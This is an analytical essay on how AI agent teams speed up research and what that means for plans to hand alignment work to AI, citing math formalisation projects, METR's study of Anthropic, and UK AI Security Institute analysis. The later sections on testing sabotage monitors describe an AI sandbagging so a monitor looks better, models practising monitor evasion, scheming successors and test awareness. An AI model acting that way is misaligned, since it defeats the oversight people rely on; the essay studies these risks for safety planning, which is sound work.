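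Mathematicians have probably spent more than 440 working years on the problem. Five people working full-time since 1934, when Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a looser sense, would have reached that total. The number of hours therefore can't explain why the agents succeeded. The agents could build on what mathematicians had published, and they may also have been better mathematicians individually or better at working together. OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of what one agent could do alone, so it is hard to tell which.

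A smaller result from the same week took much less work. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down even with no outside force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years for one person.

An agent-hour was also cheap. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that is $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs are unknown, but *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

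### Two proofs with far fewer agents

Two other projects in 2026 used agents to translate existing proofs into Lean. Unlike the Navier–Stokes agents, these agents had a proof to follow, but the amount of work was enormous.

In August, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected the translation to take years. The agents took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way. A team of 1,000 agents running a newer model later reproduced the result (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a time of 30 hours, apparently for the same run.

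In October, Axiom Math finished translating the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, into formal language. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

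| Project | Agents | Time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | up to 880,000 |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | about 5,000 |
| Fermat, August | dozens | 11 days | 6,000–26,000 |
| Fermat, repeated | 1,000 | 30 hours | 30,000 |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 14,000–57,000 |

The ranges take "dozens" to mean anything from 24 to 99 and assume that the agents worked round the clock.

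The number of agents also doesn't reflect the work people did. OpenAI's researchers chose which versions of the problem to give to which groups of agents, moved agents to the most promising one, and passed the best ideas between groups. Axiom's project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. The August Fermat run needed the least help. People occasionally told the agents what to do first, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

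### Is a fast crowd of human-level copies still human-level?

Suppose one copy of a model is exactly as good as one alignment researcher at every task, and a company runs 10,000 copies at many times human speed. There is a reasonable case for still calling the model human-level. The term describes skill, and a university isn't superhuman just because it employs 10,000 people. The number of copies depends on how many chips a company owns, so if the label depended on that number, the same model could be human-level at one company and superhuman at another. A competent person could also still follow any single piece of the model's work, as Leike's plan requires.

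The case against is that nobody will ever have only one copy. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained its first human-level researcher can usually run thousands of them straight away. Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic, for example, offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. On the output reading, then, the company would go from no automated researchers to a superhuman workforce, without any period in which its AI did about as much as a person.

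The second argument matters more to someone writing a safety plan, because the plan must cover everything the laboratory produces in a month, not just the reports people have time to read.

But more copies can't always make up for a missing skill. Suppose 101 reviewers each judge correctly whether a study is sound 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, however many copies there are. The accuracy of real copies would be somewhere in between, since they don't always give the same answer. A laboratory that multiplied Model X by 10,000 would get an enormous amount of code, but its judgements of safety might be hardly any better.

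So "human-level" combines the quality of one copy, its speed, the number of copies, and how well they can divide the work. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly has separate terms for AI that is superhuman in quality, in speed, or as a collective. Of the four readings of "human-level", the average and every-task readings are about the quality of one copy, while the output reading depends on all four factors.

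### How well copies divide the work

The Fermat project nearly failed because the work was hard to divide among agents. In early attempts, the agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic then switched to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each statement is a separate job, so one agent can assume an earlier theorem and use it to prove a later one while another agent is still proving the earlier one.

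This only works if the statements are right, because a proof that relies on a false one is wasted. So other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. With the work divided like this, the agents went faster than even they expected. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take "1–3 weeks", and they finished it that evening.

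Few kinds of research divide into separate tasks this neatly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a definite request and return a definite answer. They have trouble when they must work together as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A proof in Lean suits the first arrangement very well, but a team still arguing about what "honesty" should mean in its experiments is closer to the second.

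Software is somewhere in between. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that can compile the Linux operating system, for about $20,000. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the project to warn that a single dependency can hold up all 16 agents.

Even in mathematics, the gain from working in parallel can be modest. Han Yangmei's *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes another attempt to check parts of the finite-group classification with AI. One of its theorems depended on 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies had 458 levels. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time.

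### Experiments that have to wait for each other

The time experiments take to run also limits the speed of empirical research. Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments, each depending on the result of the last. Each runs for three days, and before each one a human researcher needs two days to interpret the latest result and plan the next step, so the project takes 100 days.

If an AI cuts the two days of thinking to an hour, the project takes about 61 days. The AI thinks 48 times as fast as the researcher but finishes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the experiments would take 60 days.

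Extra copies don't know which second experiment to run until the first one finishes, but a laboratory with enough chips can run some experiments in advance. If each experiment has two possible results, the laboratory can run the first experiment, both possible second ones and all four possible third ones at the same time. It then completes three stages in three days instead of nine, but runs seven experiments instead of three. Working through the whole project three stages at a time takes about 21 days and 45 experiments. Running all twenty stages at once would take more than a million experiments.

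Better judgement can save more time than faster thinking. A researcher who thought at human speed but needed only ten of the twenty experiments would finish in 50 days, ahead of the AI that plans each step in an hour. This is one reason research taste, which TasteVal measures under a fixed budget of computing time, matters so much.

Purely theoretical work doesn't have to wait for three-day experiments. At 48 times human speed, a hundred days of human thinking take about two days. Some steps still depend on others, and agents may want to run a calculation, but most of the time is spent thinking, which AI can speed up. This helps explain how OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days.

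The checking was also unusually quick. Lean checked the steps of Anthropic's Fermat proof, and another program confirmed that it proved the right theorem, so nobody has to read its 13 million lines to trust it.

Conceptual alignment research is also theoretical, but no program can check it. Suppose the twenty steps are arguments instead of experiments, and a person must examine each one for three days before the AI can safely build on it. The project then takes 61 days again. The laboratory could let the AI continue without waiting, as the Fermat agents did when they assumed unproved theorems, but in mathematics Lean would eventually expose a false one.

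### The slow corporation

These examples describe single projects. To explore how much faster a whole AI company would go, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, May 2025) compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
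| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Leading AI company that has hired quickly | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once AI does all its research, with 200,000 copies of an AI as good as the best human researchers, each working 50 times as fast. Working day and night accounts for a factor of three of that speed.

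Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If that is right, a similarly large increase in labour should help about as much as SlowCorp's shortage hurts. AutomatedCorp should therefore improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is twenty times.

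Someone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labour stops helping at exactly the speed and number of today's human researchers. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could use the same argument to conclude that thinking at our speed would help them little, and they would be wrong.

AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers, each working 50 times as fast, which gives it 2,500 times the labour. Even on Greenblatt's guess, it makes progress only 20 times as fast.

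Some of the loss comes from dividing the work. The post represents this with an exponent, λ:

effective number of researchers = (actual number)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the work done, and if λ is 0, extra staff add nothing. Greenblatt and Lifland in effect assume a λ of 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers, so 50 times as many people do only about three times as much work. If λ is 0.7, OpenAI's 10,000 agents would do as much work as about 630 agents that divided their work perfectly. If it is 0.4, the equivalent would be about 40.

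In Anthropic's two Fermat runs, the work went about nine times as fast with 1,000 agents as with dozens. That gives a rough exponent of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on how many agents the first run used. The true figure is probably lower, because the second run also used a newer model that writes faster. People had also found an exceptionally good way to divide this task.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations* raised several objections to the comparison:

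- SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no idea what to do with them. Present methods of AI research suit the present ratio of people to chips, so SlowCorp might fail because it hadn't adapted. A company that had always worked under those conditions would do better, which makes the fall from NormalCorp a poor guide to the gain from automation.
- The scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest models, because methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. More researchers can't create more of these experiments.
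- A thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reader who suggested this agreed with the model overall but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than twentyfold.

In response to the objection about large experiments, Greenblatt replied that a company could settle for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. It would give up perhaps four years of progress in return for much faster research. A critic found this plausible but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models, for example, by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2. The post assumes that AI researchers have become diverse enough not to keep repeating the same insights, but the way Anthropic's August agents converged is a reason to doubt that.

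The thought experiment is most useful as a consistency check on people who believe both that slower researchers would cripple a company and that faster ones would hardly help it. It can't establish whether research would go 5 or 20 times faster, because the starting guess and the symmetry both rest on intuition. Companies have since begun to measure their own acceleration. The thought experiment is also about progress in algorithms, and alignment research that relies on people's judgement would presumably speed up less.

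### What to write instead of "human-level"

A bootstrapping plan could replace the word with a short specification for each kind of research task:

- Quality: how one copy compares with a named expert baseline.
- Speed: how long a copy takes over a piece of work that takes the expert a day.
- Number: how many copies the laboratory can run while leaving enough chips for experiments.
- Division: how much sooner a team of 100 copies finishes than a team of 10.
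- Waiting: how much of the work has to wait for an experiment or a human reviewer.

For designing experiments, the entry might say that one copy matches the best of three experts, plans in an hour what takes them two days, and runs as 2,000 copies. It might also say that a hundred copies finish in half the time ten take, that each experiment takes three days, and that the reviewers can check 40 results a month. A reader could tell from this entry that the reviewers were the bottleneck, but not from the phrase "human-level at designing experiments".

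Researchers already measure the quality of a single copy fairly often. Measuring how well work divides among copies would take a separate experiment, in which teams of different sizes work on the same problem with the same model and the same total computing time for experiments. The Fermat runs come close to this, but the model changed between them.

Quality changes mainly when a company trains a new model, but it can run more copies whenever it gets more chips. A company that had shown its safeguards were adequate for 100 copies would need to test them again before running 10,000 copies of the same model.

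## Mixed teams of people and AI at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already divide their research between people and AI. A laboratory following a bootstrapping plan would do the same for most of the plan. Estimates of how much this speeds up their research range from hardly at all to about double.

### How the human share limits the team

Suppose AI takes over a share p of a team's work at a negligible cost in time. People still have to do the remaining 1 − p. If they spend all their time on that, the team's output rises by at most a factor of

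1 / (1 − p)

If p is 90%, a project that used to take people 100 hours takes them 10, so they can finish up to ten times as many projects. The limit rises to 100 times as many if p is 99%, and 1,000 times if p is 99.9%. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, which gives the most a program can speed up when only part of it can run in parallel.

The formula treats the AI's share of the work as taking no time, so it makes no difference how far the AI exceeds people at that share. If people keep doing the five tasks at which the hypothetical Model X trails the expert, and those tasks take up half of a researcher's hours, the team can at most double its output, even if the next version of Model X is ten times better at coding.

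Most of the gain from automation comes at the end, since automating the first half of the work only doubles output, while going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. This fits Leike's remark to Filan that the really large gains would come only once AI was doing almost everything. It also helps explain the gap between two of Ryan Greenblatt's guesses. He thought a fully automated AI company might improve its algorithms twenty times as fast as an ordinary one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

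Thomas Kwa of METR has applied the rule to coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, then speeding up coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

The fixed proportion is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people may write more of it and think less about each piece. Anthropic's August agents, for example, tried many methods where a human researcher would have thought hard and picked one or two. Working this way turns some human work into AI work, which increases p. A team that reorganises around the AI can therefore exceed the formula's limit, which assumes that the team keeps doing research in the same way.

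### The time it takes to check

AI work takes human time if somebody has to check it. Suppose a task would take a person eight hours, and checking the AI's version takes half an hour. A reviewer can then check 16 tasks in the time a researcher would have needed to do one, so output can rise to at most 16 times its previous level, even if the AI does everything else.

Both limits fit into one formula, in which r is the checking time as a share of the time the work would have taken a person (here 1/16):

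1 / (1 − p + r)

| Share automated (p) | Limit without checking | Limit with half an hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 13.8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 15.7 |
| 100% | none | 16 |

Checking AI's work takes up little of people's time when AI does half of the work, but most of it when AI does nearly all of the work. Raising AI's share from 99% to 99.9% would multiply output by ten if checking took no time, but adds only about 14% once checking is counted.

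The reviewer checks sixteen pieces in a day, but they may not all be sound. If only a quarter are, as with Model X, the reviewer ends the day with four sound pieces.

A laboratory can raise the limit by finding work that takes much less time to check than to do. If a month of work, or 160 hours, takes four hours to check, the limit is 40. For a proof that Lean can check, the limit can be very large. Conceptual research is at the other extreme. If a reviewer has to think about an argument for as long as it would have taken to write one, r is 1 and the team gains nothing.

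Reviewers could also check only one piece in ten, which would raise the limit from 16 to 160. The laboratory would then already need good reason to trust the AI on the other nine. That may be a sensible risk for routine code, but when the research is meant to establish whether an AI is trustworthy, it comes close to assuming that the AI is.

### Anthropic: about twice as fast

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One task with a clear score was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another task, which depends on expert judgement, was LMCA, the set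 of rated arguments that makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

In its *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model was "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and it described the results of external testing as consistent with this. The card also includes METR's own summary, which METR drafted and Anthropic had the chance to edit before METR approved the final text.

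METR was by then working on a much longer study, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, though it supplied free tokens. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems.

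METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who left out the unreleased models could think that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

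When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR's estimate is therefore compatible with the system card's statement six weeks earlier that AI had not doubled the pace.

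Anthropic's own wording had a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, and in November Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met.

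None of this shows that AI does half of the research at Anthropic, even though the formula gives a doubling when p is 50%. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, and AI researchers don't increase the supply of chips. Researchers' output may have risen by much more than the index suggests.

METR found that people were still essential. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". It is hard for outsiders to learn which human tasks are slowing the company down, and by how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration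 over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this against the redacted evidence. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. For a bootstrapping plan, this may be the most important omission. The doubling applies to progress on well-specified tasks, mostly ones with clear answers, and it could occur without a similar gain in alignment research. If AI could take over 95% of capabilities work but only 80% of alignment work, capabilities work could speed up by at most 20 times and alignment work by at most 5 times. Carlsmith worries most about this outcome, and METR's figures can't confirm it or rule it out.

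### Google DeepMind: no significant speed-up

A month before METR's study, Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even though AI was automating some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The article also reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

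The 88% can't be used to calculate p, because it is a share of code changes and p is a share of working time. A change counts as steered whether a person spends a minute telling an agent which file to edit or rewrites most of the change. If people were needed for 88% of working time, p would be 12% and output could rise by at most 14%, which would fit the finding of no significant speed-up very well.

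If people still work on 88% of a team's changes, how much AI speeds up the team depends on how long they spend on each one. Suppose the team has 100 changes to make, each of which used to take eight hours, and AI makes 12 of them unaided. If people spend half an hour on each of the other 88, they work for 44 hours instead of 800, and the team is 18 times as fast. If they spend seven hours on each, they work for 616 hours, and the team is only 1.3 times as fast.

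The share of code that AI writes is just as misleading. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three-quarters of new code across Google, and human developers review it. Using that share as p would give a limit of 4 times instead of 1.14. Neither number includes the time people spend on reviewing or on work other than code, such as deciding which experiment to run. To use the formula, a company would have to record how many hours people spend on each kind of research task and compare that with how long the same tasks took without AI.

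At Google, AI agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. A sixfold speedup on one well-defined task can easily have no visible effect on the overall pace of work if such tasks are a small part of that work or if the time saved is spent waiting for something else.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The remark seems to contradict the October report. The situation may have changed in the meantime, or the two could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep its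 index rising at the same rate. If AI supplies that extra research, it is a major factor in the gains even though progress doesn't accelerate.

The October finding is better evidence about speed than the remark, because it refers to a measured trend and the remark includes no number, but it is still a company's measurement of itself. METR's study of Anthropic had outside investigators, but most of the evidence was kept secret, so neither company has published a figure that the public can fully check. The contrast between the companies might be real, or it might come from their using different indices. METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models, which suggests that some of the contrast comes from measurement.

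### Where the work piles up

Codreanu and colleagues (2026) conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Their study, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which would raise output by about 21% at most in a forty-hour week. Yet 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% that it had shrunk.

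A backlog like this can build up quickly. A laboratory that used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test all ten might, with AI, come up with fifteen and test eleven. It would make 10% more progress, but after a year it would have 48 untested hypotheses. Choosing which to test would become a larger part of the job, and this is one of the skills for which there is least evidence that AI has matched people.

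Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. It also discusses how to keep peer review from being overwhelmed.

Software has the same problem further along. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. The formula needs a small change here, because AI made coding faster without making it free. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast, output rises by a factor of

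1 / (1 − p + p/s)

At the highest figure, s is 2.8. Output 1.3 times as high then implies that p is about 36%, so coding would be roughly a third of the work of releasing software. That is plausible, but the extra code might also have been worth less.

Teams can ease the bottleneck. Google Cloud (2025) concluded from a survey of software developers that a larger volume of changes makes software unstable when teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. Teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems gained from AI, while those with slow processes and tightly connected systems saw little or no benefit.

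Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks could double while scientists' hypotheses went untested, perhaps partly because a benchmark gives quick feedback and a company can run many benchmarks without hiring anyone. The scientists had to test their ideas in the world. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A team with a good benchmark for deception can get quick feedback, but deciding whether that benchmark measures deception is more like testing the scientists' hypotheses.

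### Whether people still improve the result

The formulas assume that people do their share of the work better than the AI would. Otherwise, a laboratory could avoid the limit by having the AI do everything.

AI alone still performs poorly on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. In the test, AI agents received the problem behind a recent paper they had never seen. Human researchers had solved it by inventing a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find their own technique that worked as well. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

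This is consistent with Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal, whose problems apparently didn't need a new technique. InnovationEval also sets a very high standard by comparing the agents with one successful paper. Most human projects don't produce anything that good, so a typical research team with the same problem and budget might have failed too. The test shows that AI can't yet be relied on to replace the best human research, but it is weaker evidence about whether an average researcher would improve the agents' work.

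People's contributions to parts of a project can already be unnecessary. Anthropic's August agents did not need human-written starting ideas, although people still had to design the study's checks.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is older but is the broadest comparison of mixed teams with AI alone. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The AI systems in these experiments are now far out of date, but the pattern depends on whether people know when to overrule the AI, not on how good the AI is in absolute terms.

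Suppose an AI correctly judges 90 of 100 studies as sound or unsound. A human reviewer overrules it twenty times, correcting six of its ten mistakes but also reversing fourteen correct judgements. The team gets 82 right, fewer than the AI alone, even though the reviewer caught most of its errors. The Boston consultants made the opposite mistake by overruling GPT-4 too rarely on the task it couldn't do. Both mistakes are more likely with a jagged AI, because its record on one kind of task is a poor guide to when it needs correcting on another.

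Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for safety research, because it counts all errors equally. If the fourteen reversals led the laboratory to reject sound studies, it lost some time and money, but the six corrections may have stopped it from trusting a dangerous model if they kept it from accepting unsound studies. A laboratory could reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers the team's overall accuracy, and accept the limit of 16 that the review imposes, as long as the reviewer catches unsound studies that the AI would have accepted.

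## From one threshold to task-by-task delegation: the UK AI Security Institute's analysis

Whether a laboratory should keep a human reviewer depends on the task, and can change with every new model. In 2023, Leike described a gradual handover of tasks to AI but left most of the details open. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this handover might unfold over several generations of AI, and argue that it could end in disaster even if no AI tries to deceive anyone.

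### From one generation to the next

In the Institute's account, each round of the bootstrapping plan ends with an overall safety assessment. Human researchers and many copies of the current model, Agent N, estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. The developer deploys Agent N+1 if that probability is high enough.

The assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research. If they cannot, the developer has no sound basis for assessing the next generation, even if Agent N+1 is honest.

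Mistakes can add up along such a chain. If each assessment independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 82%.

In the early stages, agents build test environments, watch other models for bad behaviour and try to improve alignment scores. This is roughly what Anthropic's agents did in 2026. People set the targets and write the safety assessment, so they still make the judgements the conclusion depends on: whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has gamed a measure, and whether the tests cover enough situations.

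In the later stages, agents invent new lines of research and metrics for them, as people at OpenAI did with weak-to-strong training and the PGR score. Agents also write more and more of the safety assessment, which may come to use concepts that people don't recognise. People read the results, give general directions and divide up the budget, much as a research funder does.

### Four questions for each task

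Between those stages, someone has to decide when each task changes hands. A laboratory could ask four questions about a task:

1. How good is the AI at it, compared with a named group of experts?
2. If the AI makes a mistake, will anyone catch it?
3. What does a mistake cost if nobody catches it?
4. What dangerous skills does the AI need for the task?

The first three combine into one number:

expected loss = error rate × share of errors nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error

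Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 20% of the programs it writes, tests catch 95% of those mistakes, and each mistake they miss wastes two working days. The expected loss per program is 0.02 working days, or about ten minutes, so the laboratory should let the AI write the code.

Now suppose the same AI is wrong in only 5% of its judgements about whether a model is safe, but people catch just a fifth of these errors, so 4% of its judgements are wrong and go unnoticed. A human expert might be wrong 10% of the time, but if colleagues catch 70% of the expert's errors because they are familiar mistakes, only 3% of the expert's judgements are wrong and go unnoticed. The AI is then the more dangerous choice, even though it makes half as many errors.

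Uncaught errors are also unusually harmful in alignment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Institute's alignment team, explains this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI to be good at making money could train it with a pretend trading account, a real one, or a whole company. Each gives more direct feedback than the one before and risks more money, but the developer could survive several failures even with the company. Testing an alignment method for superintelligence directly means deploying a superintelligence, and if the method failed, there might be nobody left to learn from the failure.

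The question about dangerous skills doesn't fit the formula, because the harm comes from what the AI could do with those skills outside the task.

### Seven tasks in one project

Suppose a team wants to test a monitor, a second AI that reads everything a coding agent does and raises the alarm if the agent sabotages the code. With the models of late 2026, the team might answer the four questions like this:

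| Task | How good is AI? | Will anyone catch errors? | Cost of an uncaught error | Dangerous skills | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find earlier studies | Very good | Usually, except for omissions | Some repeated work | None | AI |
| Define sabotage | Little evidence | Rarely | The study measures the wrong thing | Knowing how an AI could do harm | People, with suggestions from AI |
| Write sabotaged programs | Probably good | Partly | The monitor looks better than it is | Hiding sabotage from a monitor | An isolated AI, and people |
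| Write the test code | Very good | Usually | A few days, or a false result | Few | AI |
| Run 2,000 trials | Very good | Yes, from the logs | A few hours | Using the company's servers | AI with limited access |
| Interpret the results | Good, but careless about noise | Sometimes, by repeating trials | Later studies build on a false result | Few | AI drafts, people decide |
| Decide whether to rely on the monitor | Unknown | Perhaps only after an accident | Possibly a catastrophe | Knowing what the monitor misses | People |

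Writing the sabotaged programs is the hardest task to assign. People can run a program to check that it does harm, but they can't easily tell whether the AI hid the harm as well as it could. If the AI holds back, the monitor will catch everything and look excellent. The team could also have people and several different models write programs, then compare how many of each group's programs get past the monitor. It should avoid using the model that the monitor will later watch, since that would give the model practice at evading it.

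Even the test code is less crisp than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

These answers apply only to particular models, and a better model can be a reason to take a task back from AI. If the next model is much better at hiding sabotage, it will write more useful test programs, but the team may no longer be able to contain it safely while it writes them. A single "human-level" threshold can't account for this, because it works only if more skill always makes an AI more suitable for the job.

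### Honest systems and undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues examine one way the programme could fail, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody has noticed, and the developer confidently deploys a misaligned model. They set aside two other possible failures, one in which the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research, and one in which people and agents don't find a way to align the next generation but know that they haven't.

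The argument depends on tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus, but are much less reliable at judging whether a scientific theory is on the right track. In the nineteenth century most physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that light waves supposedly travelled through, although they had no good evidence for it. Asking more physicists wouldn't have helped, because most of them shared the mistake, and an AI that learnt from their approval would have learnt it too.

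Bowkis and colleagues identify three such tasks in alignment: deciding what a test on a stand-in implies about the real danger, combining many pieces of evidence, and choosing directions for a whole body of research. Physicists eventually corrected their mistake, with Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have eighteen years, or the chance to run a second experiment, if the first error leads someone to deploy a misaligned AI.

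Human research has the same weakness, so the comparison that matters is whether AI makes it worse. The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Optimisation pressure: training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, more strongly than a career rewards a person for it. The errors that survive training are the ones reviewers miss.
- Alien mistakes: AI systems go wrong in ways that people don't expect. For example, models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an experiment could give itself away to the model under test through details that no reviewer would check.
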